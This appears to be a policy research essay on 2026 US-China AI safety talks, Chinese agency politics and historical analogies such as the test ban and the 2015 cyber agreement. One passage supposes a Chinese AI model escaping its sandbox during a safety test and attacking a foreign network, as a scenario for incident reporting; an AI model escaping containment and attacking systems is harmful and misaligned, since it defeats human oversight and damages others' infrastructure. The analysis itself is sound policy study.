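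The leaders did not sign a joint document. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own summary of what it had agreed to. The two summaries, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

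The White House and Chinese accounts differ in two details. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text called it AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but Trump had adopted it as a new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to future systems. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November.

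CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave his fullest description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

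Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remained under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm goods and energy. Xinhua's Chinese-language account also reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

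Xi's reported remarks on AI at the Shenzhen meeting were narrower than those in September. He again called for joint work on safety, but he did not mention AI's benefits or appeal to the two countries to draw on each other's strengths. The new chip rules might explain the omissions, because it would be odd to praise an open exchange of strengths days after losing access to foreign data centres. But the meeting lasted only about an hour and the account of it is brief, so the omissions may mean nothing. Either way, cooperation on AI risk stayed on Xi's agenda after a new hostile measure.

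American officials described a larger result. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported.

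Xinhua's account contains neither agreement. Beijing may have left out a promise it made, or the Americans may have reported a general remark about human control as a commitment. The military agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima statement, so for now it is the firmer of the two.

Trump's views also make the promise of joint rules uncertain. Rules he wrote with Xi would be new guardrails on AI, and in September he had said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

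### Who speaks for China

| | Geneva, 2024 | Talks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | Yang Tao, a foreign ministry department head | He Lifeng, vice premier in charge of trade talks |
| Other Chinese bodies named | Central foreign affairs office, science and industry ministries, NDRC, CAC | Commerce ministry |
| US lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury |
| US pressure | Rising | Mixed: a tariff truce and H200 licences, but chip controls still in force and tighter from November |
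| Result | One meeting, no joint statement | Agreement to set up an incident channel and hold further sessions |

The commerce ministry gave the clearest official description of the new arrangement. Its spokesman said on 24 September that follow-up work on the first AI dialogue would continue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times. He did not say which other agencies took part.

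The foreign ministry had thus lost the lead to economic officials. If the MSS or another security agency had taken over the talks, that would have been strong evidence for the claim. None did, which should lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 40%, based on the invented odds given earlier for such a transfer.

Even that may overstate the change, because Washington influenced who led for China. Trump gave the talks to his Treasury secretary, whose usual Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng. In the earlier Geneva round, officials from the State Department and National Security Council had met a Chinese diplomat. Beijing seems to have matched the American choice both times, so its choice of lead is limited evidence of who holds power in Beijing.

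It suggests another way Washington can shift influence inside the Chinese government. When American officials made AI part of the trade talks, they gave He and the commerce ministry a say over AI safety, which neither had handled much before. This shift resulted from the American choice of negotiator and had little to do with hostility.

He Lifeng has more authority than Yang Tao did. As a vice premier he can settle disputes between ministries, and as a former head of the NDRC he knows the agency that coordinates AI policy. His involvement also puts cooperation on safety at risk, because officials who bargain over tariffs, minerals and chips in the same meetings may treat an AI warning system as another concession to trade, and suspend it when the truce breaks down.

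The new chip rules produced no visible change in the senior team around Xi. Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng attended both the September and November summits. Wang is the foreign minister, so diplomats are still involved. Cai has a post on the Party's national security commission, but his attendance is weak evidence that security officials have a voice, because he is also Xi's chief of staff and would probably attend such a meeting whatever its subject. The only addition in Shenzhen was Huang Kunming, the Party leader of Guangdong, the province that hosted the summit.

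### What the governments have not settled

Officials have said little about how the incident channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not defined a serious incident. The Chinese account of Shenzhen gives no date for another session of the dialogue and does not report that the November session took place.

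The missing details matter for who holds power in Beijing. Suppose a Chinese model escapes its sandbox during a safety test and attacks a computer network abroad. The company would know first. The CAC would want a report, the MSS might treat the escape as a secret, and the commerce ministry would have the contacts in Washington. If all three agencies had to clear a warning, it could arrive too late to help. If the MSS could block it, security officials would have a veto over cooperation even if they never attended a summit.

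A communication channel is also of little use if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart for political reasons, even though a telephone line was available.

Scientists have no announced role in the official talks. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be difficult without technical staff, whom He Lifeng's trade officials could ask the CAC or CnAISDA's member laboratories to provide. Turning to the CAC would bring in a regulator that has mostly tested for political content, while turning to the laboratories would give advocates of risk cooperation a formal part in relations with Washington for the first time.

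Unofficial talks have continued alongside the official ones. In October, experts met at the Brookings Institution to discuss practical ways to run the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Their ideas may reach officials, but outside advisers are in a weaker position than members of the delegation.

### Agreement under controls, and during a thaw

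China agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, although the US chip controls had been in place for almost four years, many Chinese AI organisations were on the Entity List, and the White House had accused China of stealing American AI a few months earlier. US pressure therefore does not always give opponents of cooperation the upper hand in Beijing. Xi's renewed call for coordination in Shenzhen, right after further restrictions, supports the same conclusion.

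The talks fit a more modest version of the claim, that pressure makes cooperation harder and easing it makes cooperation more likely, though neither is decisive alone. The Geneva talks took place under rising pressure and produced no agreement. The 2026 talks produced one, during a tariff truce and with some chip sales restored.

The comparison is weak evidence because so much else changed between 2024 and 2026. The United States had a different president, who wanted trade deals and liked meeting Xi. AI models had become far more capable. The talks had moved to officials who could trade concessions on tariffs and minerals. Any of these changes could explain the better result even if US pressure had no effect on Chinese politics. The Lima statement also fits the modest version of the claim rather poorly, since Xi agreed to it while pressure was heavy and relations had not thawed.

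A smaller American measure would test the modest version of the claim better than another summit would. If Washington blacklisted a Chinese AI lab while the trade truce held, and Beijing then removed technical staff from the dialogue or put a security agency in charge, it would be hard to attribute the change to a general decline in relations.

### Did pressure or fear bring Beijing to the table?

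Some of the same events could support the opposite claim, that American pressure made China more willing to talk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls, partly because of economic trouble at home. A dialogue on AI risk would be an easy way to keep Washington interested in a calmer relationship. In September the two sides extended their tariff truce to January 2027, which gave China some of the time it wanted.

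But pressure is usually meant to extract something the other side would rather not give, and there is little sign that China had to be forced into more talks on AI risk. It had already attended some in 2024, and in September 2026 it was Bessent who had to announce that the US was open to discussing shared risks. The dialogue did not get China better chips either. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

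Fear of American models is a more convincing motive than fear of American sanctions. Chow reports that senior officials in both countries became more worried about AI after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The summit that revived the talks took place the next month. The incident channel also fits this danger, since a government under attack by an AI system would want to know quickly whether the other government had ordered the attack. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos in his essay on AI risks.

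In 2025, months before Mythos came out, Trump accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing, so the model can help explain why AI was on the agenda but not why the leaders met. If Mythos did lead Chinese officials to join the talks, the cause was an American company's technical progress, not US pressure.

### Did the two leaders simply decide?

A fourth account is that Trump and Xi chose to talk about AI and their agencies followed their instructions. Xi came close to saying this in Shenzhen, when he called the leading role of diplomacy between the two presidents irreplaceable and said that communication between their teams must keep up. Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

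Such statements deserve some skepticism, since officials in both capitals have good reason to credit their president. Chinese accounts of trade talks routinely attribute progress to the consensus of the two heads of state, regardless of who had the idea. The timing is better evidence that the leaders drove the dialogue. They agreed to talks in May, and the two governments announced little until officials met in New York four days before the next summit. The agencies could have started in June if they had wanted the dialogue for their own reasons.

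The presidents' subordinates, however, seem to have worked out the details. Kelly and colleagues report that American officials announced the plan for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in September, so neither president is likely to have designed it. The leaders probably decided to hold talks on AI and left Bessent and He Lifeng to find something the talks could produce.

This account explains the 2026 talks at least as well as a shift of power between Chinese agencies does, and needs fewer assumptions. It also implies that the talks are fragile, because they depend on Trump and Xi getting along. One quarrel could end them, even if no hard-liner in Beijing had gained influence. The two men expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A working session on AI in the spring, with technical staff present and no summit to prepare for, would be more informative because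 it would show that agencies on both sides had developed their own reasons to continue.

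## Two earlier cases: nuclear arms control and the 2015 cyber agreement

Historians and participants have described two earlier disputes in more detail than outsiders can give about the one over AI. In the 1990s China argued internally about whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. In 2015 it promised the United States that it would not steal business secrets by hacking. Foreigners pressed for restraint in both cases, but different groups opposed it. The army and the weapons laboratories resisted the test ban, while the security agencies played little part. In 2015 the leadership sent its top security official to negotiate.

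### How China acquired arms control experts

China's weapons scientists were at first sceptical of arms control. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Premier Zhou Enlai asked for a response from Zhu Guangya, a physicist who helped to run China's bomb project. Zhu called the ban "a big scam", according to Wang's history *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done nearly all the tests they needed, while China had not yet tested a bomb.

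Foreign universities then helped train a different kind of expert. From the early 1980s, Stanford University hosted scholars from institutes of the Chinese foreign ministry and armed forces, and Princeton and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, later ran similar programmes. Some of their trainees founded arms control courses at Chinese universities. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, estimates that China had three to four times as many specialists by 2000 as twenty years earlier.

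China's nuclear weapons designers joined in 1988, when Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who was advising China on a particle collider, proposed regular private talks like those he already held with Soviet scientists. About 30 Chinese came to hear him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu needed permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and did not attend the sessions. At the next round, in October, Zhu's colleagues reported to him every night and he told them what to ask. In 1991 he became chairman of a permanent Chinese group for such talks.

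That year, Zhu told the Americans that people had exaggerated the military importance of nuclear weapons. But he and his colleagues used what they knew about arms control to help China finish its weapons. In 1986 they had persuaded the government to speed up underground testing before a ban could stop it, and they did so again in 1992. Wang thinks they joined the talks partly to find out what restrictions were coming.

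Wang notes that the talks' effect on Chinese policy is hard to measure because Chinese archives are closed. Panofsky believed the talks had helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, meaning blasts for civilian purposes. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had argued with him about this, changed his position but said his reason was pollution, not anything Panofsky had told him.

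The best-known theory of how such contact works comes from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, argues that Chinese officials accepted more limits on their own weapons because they spent more time in international security bodies. He distinguishes three processes:

- Mimicking, in which newcomers copy the procedures and language of a group so that they can function in it.
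- Social influence, in which they go along with the group to gain status or avoid disgrace.
- Persuasion, in which they come to believe what the group believes.

The difference matters for the claim about US pressure because officials who have been persuaded may keep arguing for restraint after a hostile act, while those who want American approval have less reason to do so once they think they will never get it.

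### The argument over the test ban

From January 1994 to August 1996, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. China's army and weapons laboratories told the country's leaders that it was not technically ready to sign. China had carried out far fewer tests than the United States, which could also spend much more on keeping its warheads reliable without testing. If the Americans built missile defences as well, China might no longer be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

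The foreign ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake. It added that a ban would also hold back the United States and Russia, and would help keep the world calm enough for China's economy to grow. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador to the talks, made these arguments to the military leadership himself.

According to Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, the leaders accepted the ministry's argument and rejected the military's request for more tests. The military still got much of what it wanted. China tested six times in 25 months during the talks, about twice its usual rate, and made its main concessions in Geneva only after announcing that it would stop after one more test. It signed the treaty in September 1996.

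Other explanations reduce the credit due to the ministry. Chinese leaders had said from the start that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, so they may have decided in principle before the argument began. Their weapons designers may also have been further ahead than foreigners realised. By early 1996, China was the only country still testing, and developing countries whose support it valued were asking it to stop. Japan froze its grants to China in 1995 because of the tests and promised in March 1997 to restore them.

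The reasons that Gill and Medeiros report fit social influence better than persuasion. The ministry talked about China's image, and the leaders explained their decision in terms of national interest, without suggesting that they had adopted a foreign view of security. Much of this account rests on interviews, some with participants in the dispute who might overstate their own side's role.

The division between diplomats and soldiers also had exceptions. Zou Yunhua, an army officer who assisted Zhu, wrote in 1994 that a ban was inevitable. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said the American demand for a ban on all explosions was unreasonable.

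In autumn 1997 the foreign ministry gained an arms control department, headed by Sha, even though the government was shrinking the ministry at the time. The new department was a sign that the specialists had gained influence, but it opened a year after China signed the treaty, so it cannot have caused the decision to sign.

### After the Belgrade bombing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, as War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* recounts. The US government said it was an accident, but Beijing refused to accept that explanation. Within four days, the Heritage Foundation's *Beijing Hardliners Gain Stronger Hand* (1999) claimed that the bombing had strengthened China's hardliners, though it was too early for anyone outside the Chinese leadership to know.

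The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) records a disagreement among thirteen American experts on China who met a few weeks later. Some expected Beijing to go back on its promises about weapons exports. Others thought it needed American trade too much to change course, and a few suspected that its leaders were exaggerating the crisis to gain an advantage.

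The clearest effect was that Beijing cancelled nearly all its talks with Washington on weapons proliferation until July 2000, according to Medeiros. The Los Angeles Times' *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations* reported that it kept negotiating to join the World Trade Organization. China's leaders thus gave up the exchanges that mattered most to the arms control experts while protecting the talks most important to the economy.

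Despite the freeze, Chinese and American officials met in Beijing to prepare for a 2000 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reached its first consensus in 15 years. In November 2000 China promised to publish controls on missile exports. Chinese institutes were still opening arms control programmes at about this time. None of this suggests that China's leadership had stopped listening to its arms control experts, though it does not prove that they were as influential as before.

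The army probably did gain something. A public debate about China's security ran from March until at least September 1999. Finkelstein, in *China Reconsiders Its National Security*, found that it ended with a gloomier official view of the United States and more attention to defence, though still less than to the economy. The creation that year of the military-led science body described earlier also suggests that the army gained. But the debate began with NATO's intervention in Kosovo, weeks before the bombing, and drew on older suspicions of the United States. Finkelstein also found so much disagreement within Chinese agencies that he questioned calling a whole agency "hard line".

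The arms control experts had other setbacks at about the same time. A congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets, and the Clinton administration ended a programme in which American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material. The United States was also planning missile defences. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, concludes that American policy helped create China's community of specialists, but measures such as missile defence pushed China away from arms control.

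The test ban treaty shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the Belgrade bombing. In March 1999 President Jiang Zemin promised to submit the treaty to China's legislature "very soon", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. China has never ratified it. The bombing might explain that, but so might the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October. Just before the vote, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) predicted that China would not ratify if the United States refused to. Even without the bombing, the Senate vote would have weakened the case of any Chinese diplomat who had argued that other countries would match China's restraint.

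### The 2015 cyber agreement

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. Beijing responded by suspending a cybersecurity working group that the two governments had set up the year before. US pressure reduced contact at first, but the two governments reached a cyber agreement in 2015.

In late summer 2015, weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, American newspapers reported that President Obama was preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. China quickly sent a delegation led by Meng Jianzhu, according to PBS. Meng headed the Party commission that oversees the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security (MSS). His talks with American officials included an all-night session. Fortune (2015) reported that Washington then shelved the sanctions, at least temporarily,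 partly to avoid spoiling the visit.

On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, explains that they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations. The published terms created a regular dialogue on cybercrime that would include the Chinese police, the MSS and the internet regulator. Obama repeated the threat of sanctions the same day, according to the Inquirer's *Obama issues new China sanctions threat over cybertheft* (2015).

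Xi's promise was narrow, which made it easier to make. It did not cover ordinary spying, including the recent theft of millions of personnel files from the US government, which the American intelligence chief had grudgingly admired. China had always denied stealing business secrets, so Xi could promise not to do it without admitting anything. Brookings still considered the pledge new, because China had never before accepted that hacking for commercial gain was different from other espionage.

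Experts at the time gave the pressure much of the credit. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told PBS that the threat of sanctions had gotten the Chinese to negotiate. James Lewis, a former American official, thought the indictments had helped too. The Council on Foreign Relations also said the threat seemed to have worked. The timing supports them, but they were inferring Beijing's motives from outside, and Xi also wanted a successful visit.

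### Did the hacking stop?

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had declined sharply. It found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Some of the groups were still breaking into Western companies after Xi's promise.

The early start fits the indictments fairly well, but it counts against the threat of sanctions as the cause of the whole fall. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which gave him his own reason to rein in army hackers, some of whom may have been stealing for private profit. Publicity about Chinese operations could have had an effect too. A company can count only the break-ins it detects, so hackers who became more careful would also have lowered the count.

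The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two hackers they said had worked with the MSS. By then Obama had left office, the army's reorganisation was largely complete, and the two countries were in a trade war. Any of these could explain why the hacking resumed, and some of it may never have stopped.

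### Avoidable threats and standing pressure

The 2015 cyber agreement is the best evidence so far that US pressure can win a concession from Beijing. China's leaders knew what Washington wanted, could deliver it within weeks, and had good reason to think that doing so would prevent the threatened sanctions. That made the threat avoidable, unlike standing pressure, which continues whatever the target does.

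| Measure | What China could do to end or avoid it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US missile sanctions, 1991 | Promise to follow international limits on missile exports | China promised; Washington lifted the sanctions in 1992 |
| Japan's freeze on grants, 1995 | Stop nuclear tests | China stopped in 1996; Japan promised in 1997 to restore the grants |
| Threatened cyber sanctions, 2015 | Renounce commercial hacking | China did so; Washington held back the sanctions |
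| US chip controls since 2022 | Nothing that Washington has specified | China continued to replace foreign chips |

Avoidable threats have their own weakness, because the target may not keep the promises they produce. Washington imposed missile sanctions again in 1993, and Chinese companies went on selling Iran missile parts and production technology that the promises arguably did not cover.

Meng's role also makes it harder to infer who holds power from who leads a delegation. A security agency taking over the AI talks would normally suggest that hard-liners had gained power. But in 2015 a security official took charge and China made a concession, probably because he had authority over some of the people who would have to carry it out. Pressure may thus have both given the security agencies a larger role in relations with Washington and led China to show restraint. If a future Chinese delegation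 on AI-enabled hacking included the MSS, the subject of the talks alone might explain its presence.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

China's leaders settled the test ban dispute under Jiang, when, in Finkelstein's account, policy depended on compromise within a small group. An agency that lost one argument could look for allies and try again. Xi depends much less on such compromises. Leveringhaus (2025), in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, finds that the community of nuclear strategy experts has shrunk and become more political under him. AI scientists who want to work with foreigners may therefore have less room to disagree with officials than Zhu's generation did. This objection to the test ban comparison does not apply to the cyber agreement, which Xi made himself.

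AI is also worth far more money than nuclear tests, which earned nobody a profit. Missile exports are a closer parallel, and the foreign ministry had less success in limiting those. When China sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, the ministry worried about damaging relations with Washington and Moscow. By one account that Gill and Medeiros cite, senior officials overruled it because they feared losing a lucrative sale. Advocates of limits on AI would face opposition from Alibaba, ByteDance and every ministry that expects AI to raise growth.

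The most important difference is that the main US measures against Chinese AI are already in force. No promise about safety testing would get the chip controls lifted, so a Chinese scientist who favours such a promise cannot argue that it would bring relief, whereas Meng could report at home that he had prevented sanctions.

Washington could make a threat over AI that is closer to the one it made in 2015. It has accused Chinese organisations of copying American models through distillation, and could threaten to sanction any that continue. But distillation would be harder to forbid than the theft of trade secrets, because it can consist of asking a model many questions, as ordinary customers also do.

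## Domestic explanations and the limits of outside evidence

China's economy and its leaders' confidence in Chinese technology may explain changes in AI policy better than anything Washington did. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan make this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, published in July 2025. They think leaders loosen the rules when they believe China is behind, so that companies can catch up, and tighten control when they believe it is strong. A weak economy also favours looser rules, while a strong one makes a crackdown less risky.

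### Four periods of AI policy

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules | Science ministry |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies | CAC |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules | CAC and NDRC |
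| From early 2025 | Strong, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Unsettled | Unclear in July 2025 |

The crackdown is the best evidence for a domestic cause. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought strict rules would do the industry little harm. Regulators halted financial technology company Ant Group's share sale and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The government also wiped out much of the private tutoring industry, which no American export control had affected.

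DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, convinced leaders that China had nearly caught up, but economic growth was weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. With leaders confident but the economy weak, the theory no longer gave a clear prediction. Some early signs suggested more control. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone.

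The first period fits the theory less well than the next two. China's economy was growing steadily while its leaders still thought they had to catch up in AI, so the two factors had arguably diverged before. Also, rules were scarce partly because the technology was new. And it is easy to find a cycle in only four periods, whose boundaries Singer and Sheehan drew after seeing how policy had turned out.

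### Feeling behind and feeling threatened

This theory explains the regulation of companies better than the claim about US pressure does. Washington banned chip sales to ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, yet AI rules stayed loose until 2020. They became looser again after the chip controls of October 2022, when the agencies that favour control should have gained power if the claim were right. The theory explains less about self-reliance, since Beijing launched a large chip fund every five years, regardless of the cycle. It also doesn't explain cooperation on AI risk, because China cooperated both when it felt behind, by attending the Bletchley summit, and when it felt strong, by launching CnAISDA.

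The two explanations differ most clearly when an event is hostile or humbling, but not both. ChatGPT showed Chinese leaders that they were behind, without any hostile act by the US government, and the NDRC gained a role in regulation soon afterwards, which favours the theory. The blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 was hostile but was not evidence about the quality of Chinese models. If the claim is right, such a listing should help security agencies or self-reliance advocates, but neither visibly gained from it.

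US pressure might work through the cycle, because the chip controls were hostile and also threatened to put China further behind. In late 2022, the controls looked like they might be an existential danger to Chinese AI. If they helped convince leaders to loosen the rules, US pressure weakened the officials who wanted more control, at least for a while.

An American measure that helps planners at first could help regulators a few years later. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* quotes a popular Chinese post that treated DeepSeek's success as proof that American containment had failed. Leaders who believe they have beaten the controls may feel strong enough to tighten their own rules.

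Events in 2026 do not fit the theory well. Anthropic's Mythos showed that American models were ahead at hacking, which under the theory should have led Beijing to relax its rules. Instead, officials extended travel limits and discussed export controls on Chinese models, and the minister of state security called for laws on AI research. The likely reason is that Mythos was a danger to Chinese infrastructure as well as an embarrassment. A theory about confidence needs to account for technology that frightens leaders whether or not their own companies can match it.

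Some of the Party's wish for control is also much older than US pressure on Chinese technology. The Ideas Letter traces it to the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, from which leaders learned to look for discontent early. China installed street cameras across the country in the 1990s and then built its internet filters, with equipment and help from foreign technology companies.

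### Are there any factions left to strengthen?

A different objection is that Xi has concentrated so much power that US pressure has no rival groups to strengthen or weaken. Wu's *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* (2026) gives the most developed version. Wu, who wrote speeches for Party leaders in the 1980s, argues that China has moved from what Aristotle called oligarchy, rule by a small group, to tyranny, rule by one person.

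His evidence starts with the Politburo that took office in 2012. Nine of its 25 members had ties to the former leader Hu Jintao or the Communist Youth League, and eight had ties to Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin. None was clearly Xi's protégé. By the time the 2022 Politburo was chosen, leaders with their own networks and no close connection to Xi had almost disappeared from the body.

Xi has since purged many of the people promoted under him. By April 2026 the Party had punished or begun investigating 47 members and alternates of the Central Committee, or 12.5%, compared with 0.8% at the same point in the previous term. It had also purged five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission. *Late Stalinism in Beijing* (Johnson, 2026) concluded after General Zhang Youxia's removal in January that Xi alone now commands the military. *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders* (Nye,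 2026) also describes the purges as consolidating his control.

Wu thinks competition continues among smaller groups inside Xi's own following, whose members collect evidence of each other's corruption and take it to him. But he expects these groups to argue less about policy than the old factions did, because nobody can safely promote ideas that differ fundamentally from Xi's. He therefore thinks foreign observers overstate policy differences among Chinese leaders. If he is right, an official who rises after a new US export control may have been promoted because a rival was reported for taking bribes.

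Defenders of the claim can reply that it does not require factions able to challenge Xi. Agencies still need his attention and approval, and he cannot draft every rule himself. The CAC's retreat over chatbots in 2023 suggests that other agencies could still change a policy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* argues that the older picture of competing agencies no longer fits foreign policy, but agencies may have more room to compete over domestic regulation.

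This reply preserves a weaker version of the claim. US pressure could change what Xi worries about, and the agencies that offer to deal with the new worry would then gain money and duties. Xi's change of mind and the shift of power between agencies would be two steps in the same process. Confirming this would require knowing what Xi thought before and after a US measure and who had advised him.

### What outsiders can't see

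Wu calls Party politics a "black box". His count of 47 leaves out another 25 to 30 people who disappeared from public view for unusually long periods without announcement. If foreigners can't tell whether a Central Committee member still has a job, they are unlikely to learn whether Xi read a scientist's memo. Shanaz (2026) notes that some observers read the purges as evidence that Xi is losing control, and others as proof that he is firmly in charge.

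The order of signatures on a regulation is easier to check, but it partly follows a standard list of ministries and leaves out agencies that don't sign. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) signed none of the main AI rules of 2021 to 2023. It could gain a lot of influence over AI companies, for example by questioning their staff, without signing any regulation.

Official statements are plentiful but vague. Chinese leaders often complain that foreigners control core technologies, but CSET found that official texts rarely say which technologies or which foreigners. Important decisions may also go unannounced, as when the leadership put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy.

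Specialists can read the same text and disagree about the role of US pressure. In DigiChina's collection on the Politburo's April 2025 AI session, Paul Triolo called Xi's demand for home-grown chips and software a direct response to an apparent existential threat and to American policy. Kristy Loke thought the session confirmed Xi's existing strategy. Kevin Neville saw American chip controls as one of several pressures, and compared China's behaviour with that of other governments facing economic and political instability. The published summary of the session isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

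### Why interviews can mislead

Interviews are not a reliable way around these problems, because Chinese experts who tell Americans that sanctions hurt moderates have an interest in seeing sanctions eased. The argument also makes them look more useful to both governments, and they risk almost nothing at home by blaming Washington. Hearing it from ten people adds little evidence if all ten attended the same briefing or belong to the same institute.

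American organisers of unofficial talks also benefit if their Chinese counterparts seem influential but endangered, while American supporters of tighter controls benefit if there seem to be no moderates worth protecting. Security officials in Beijing might prefer to say that American pressure has no effect, because admitting that it worked would invite more.

Testimony is stronger evidence when it is specific and against the speaker's interest. For example, a Chinese scientist might say that the science ministry stopped requesting reports in a particular month, or admit losing influence for a reason unrelated to the United States. Statements to Chinese audiences are also useful, though censorship affects them. The language of publication can be a clue to the intended audience. According to Greitens, two MSS posts defending the Counter-Espionage Law in December 2023 were the first its WeChat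 account had published in both Chinese and English.

No one appears to have systematically compared what Chinese AI experts tell foreigners with what they write for officials at home. Even a comparison limited to published articles would be useful, because many of these experts write in both Chinese and English.

### What survey experiments show

Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly varying the information people see. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three surveys of about 3,000 Chinese internet users each. They reminded some respondents that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked everyone whether China should raise or lower its own.

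| Survey | State of the trade war | Wanted higher barriers, no reminder | Wanted higher barriers, after reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Truce | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | New tariffs; Huawei blacklisted | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | Biden keeps the tariffs | 52% | 70% |

The middle row gives the result for a reminder that the United States had raised barriers against all its major trading partners. A reminder that Washington had singled out China had a similar effect. In separate experiments on high technology in the first two surveys, reminders of American restrictions also made people less willing to cooperate with foreign companies.

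Opinion changed even more between the first two surveys than after a reminder. The researchers could not randomise the trade war, so something else may have caused part of that change, but the timing is consistent with the trade war having an effect. Support for higher barriers was still about as high in 2021, long after the escalation. This persistence is a little like the ratchet in chip policy, although the tariffs were still in force and the pandemic had intervened.

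Steinberg and Tan separated the desire to restrict American trade from the desire to restrict trade in general, and found that the first explained only about 9% of the reminder's effect. American hostility seems to have made people warier of foreigners in general. If AI experts react the same way, US pressure could also damage China's cooperation with Britain or Singapore on AI risk.

In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu describe an online experiment more directly related to AI. They reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They found that the reminders made people, especially men and those with a college education, more willing to give personal data to private companies, and they think nationalism is the likely reason. The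 result looks more like support for national technology companies than for the police or counter-espionage, so it fits self-reliance better than security.

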